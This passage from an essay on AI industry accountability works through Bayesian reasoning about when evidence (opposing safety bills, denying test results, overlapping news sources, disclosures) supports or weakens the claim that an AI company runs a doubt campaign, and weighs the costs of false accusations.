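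Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is running a doubt campaign, then learns that it opposed an AI safety bill. Suppose also that a company running a campaign would oppose the bill 95 percent of the time, and an innocent company 85 percent of the time. An innocent company might oppose the bill because the rules would cost it money, because the bill is bad, or because it shares Dickinson's worry that hurried laws invite capture. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so the observer's estimate rises to only 53 percent.

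Suppose the company also publicly denied a harm that its own tests had found. Perhaps 50 percent of companies in a campaign would at some point be caught doing this, against 5 percent of innocent ones, whose press officers might not have heard about the tests. The denial therefore multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.05, or ten. Together the two pieces of evidence give odds of 1.12 × 10, or about 11.2 to 1. That is a probability of 92 percent, compared with 91 percent from the denial alone.

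The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. An observer who began at 10 percent would end at only 55 percent on the same evidence. The 5 percent figure is also doubtful, because it has to include companies that deceive the public without any industry campaign, as Meta may have done with Project Mercury. If including such companies raises the figure to 25 percent, the denial only doubles the odds, and the two pieces of evidence together give 69 percent.

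A company's call for more research is weak evidence of a doubt campaign, but proof that it had commissioned biased science would be strong evidence.

### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, once we know whether there is a campaign, one piece of evidence makes the other no more or less likely. The denial and the opposition to the bill probably fail this condition, because a company that denies a harm has a reason to oppose a bill about it, whether or not it belongs to a campaign. If every company that made such a denial also opposed the bill, the opposition would add no information, and the observer should stay at 91 percent.

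Overlap between pieces of evidence misleads the observer more when each piece looks strong. Suppose a second company makes the same denial, also against its own test results. If the two denials were independent, the odds would rise tenfold again and the observer's estimate would reach 99 percent. But perhaps both companies trusted the same outside study, which had wrongly found no harm. Once the first company had repeated the study's conclusion, the second might do the same 90 percent of the time in a campaign and 80 percent of the time without one. Its denial would then multiply the odds by only 1.125, raising the estimate from 92 to 93 percent. A joint briefing that told both companies to ignore their own tests, however, would be direct evidence of organisation.

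News reports often share a source. Several outlets covered Hecht's remark within days, but all of them were writing about the same court filing, whose quotations the publishers' lawyers had chosen, so a reader who had seen four articles still had only one piece of evidence.

Accusers can also mislead themselves by collecting only what looks suspicious. The tobacco industry's pamphlets built a false picture out of true results, and a critic can do the same by accident with damning news stories. Critics can avoid this by deciding in advance which companies, dates and sources to search, and by recording evidence both for and against the accusation. Birhane and colleagues did something like this with the Reuters sample, so it is more informative than the articles from the forum.

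### Signs that count against a campaign

Failing to find a contradicted denial is also evidence. In the example, 50 percent of companies running a campaign and 95 percent of innocent companies would have no such denial. An observer who searched thoroughly and found none should therefore lower the probability of a campaign from 50 percent to about 34 percent. The failed search is much weaker evidence if the company has published no tests, because a denial would have had nothing to contradict.

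Some conduct should lower suspicion further, because a company in a campaign would rarely risk it:

- It publishes a damaging result that outsiders were unlikely to find, as Google did with its training mistake.
- It describes the same harm in the same way to customers, investors, courts and legislators.
- It repeats a measurement after the results get worse.
- It says beforehand what finding would change its position, then changes it when the finding arrives. DuPont's promise about CFCs was too vague for anyone to check this.
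- It lets outside testers publish without its approval, or at least disclose what it removed.
- It supports a binding rule that would cost it money now, and keeps supporting the rule when it looks likely to pass.
- It contradicts its competitors in public about the harm in question.

To quantify the first of these, suppose 10 percent of companies in a campaign would publish a damaging result of that kind, compared with 40 percent of innocent companies. Publishing such a result would then divide the odds of a campaign by four, lowering the observer's estimate in the example from 92 to 74 percent.

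Promises are much weaker evidence of honesty than actions. The cigarette makers promised independent research in the Frank Statement, so a pledge to fund safety research does little to show that a company is honest. The evidence must also concern the harm in dispute. Anthropic's warning to investors about extinction is evidence that it isn't hiding that danger, but not that it has been open about other harms, such as users becoming dependent on its chatbot.

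### The cost of a false accusation

Wrongly accusing a company of running a doubt campaign can harm the public as well as the company. When OpenAI published figures on users in distress, a headline described its "staggering mental health crisis", while developers that had published no such figures escaped that kind of attention. If critics treat every disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing, companies will measure less, and the public will lose the evidence it most needs. Honest sceptics may also stop speaking if people assume that industry is paying them. Critics who have made several unfounded accusations will also find it harder to interest anyone in a well-founded one.

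Companies can make false accusations too, as OpenAI may have done when it suspected Elon Musk of backing its nonprofit critics.

Missing a real doubt campaign can do far more harm than acting against an innocent company, as the history of smoking shows. How sure one needs to be depends on what one plans to do. If *F* is the harm from acting against an innocent company and *M* is the harm from failing to act against a guilty one, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a campaign is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a false public accusation of fraud would do three times as much harm as a missed campaign should be more than 75 percent sure before accusing a company. Asking an innocent company for documents does much less harm. If it does a ninth as much harm as missing a campaign, the threshold is 10 percent.

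Legislators can now require every developer to publish its test results without deciding whether anyone is running a doubt campaign, because the information would be useful even if all the developers were honest.
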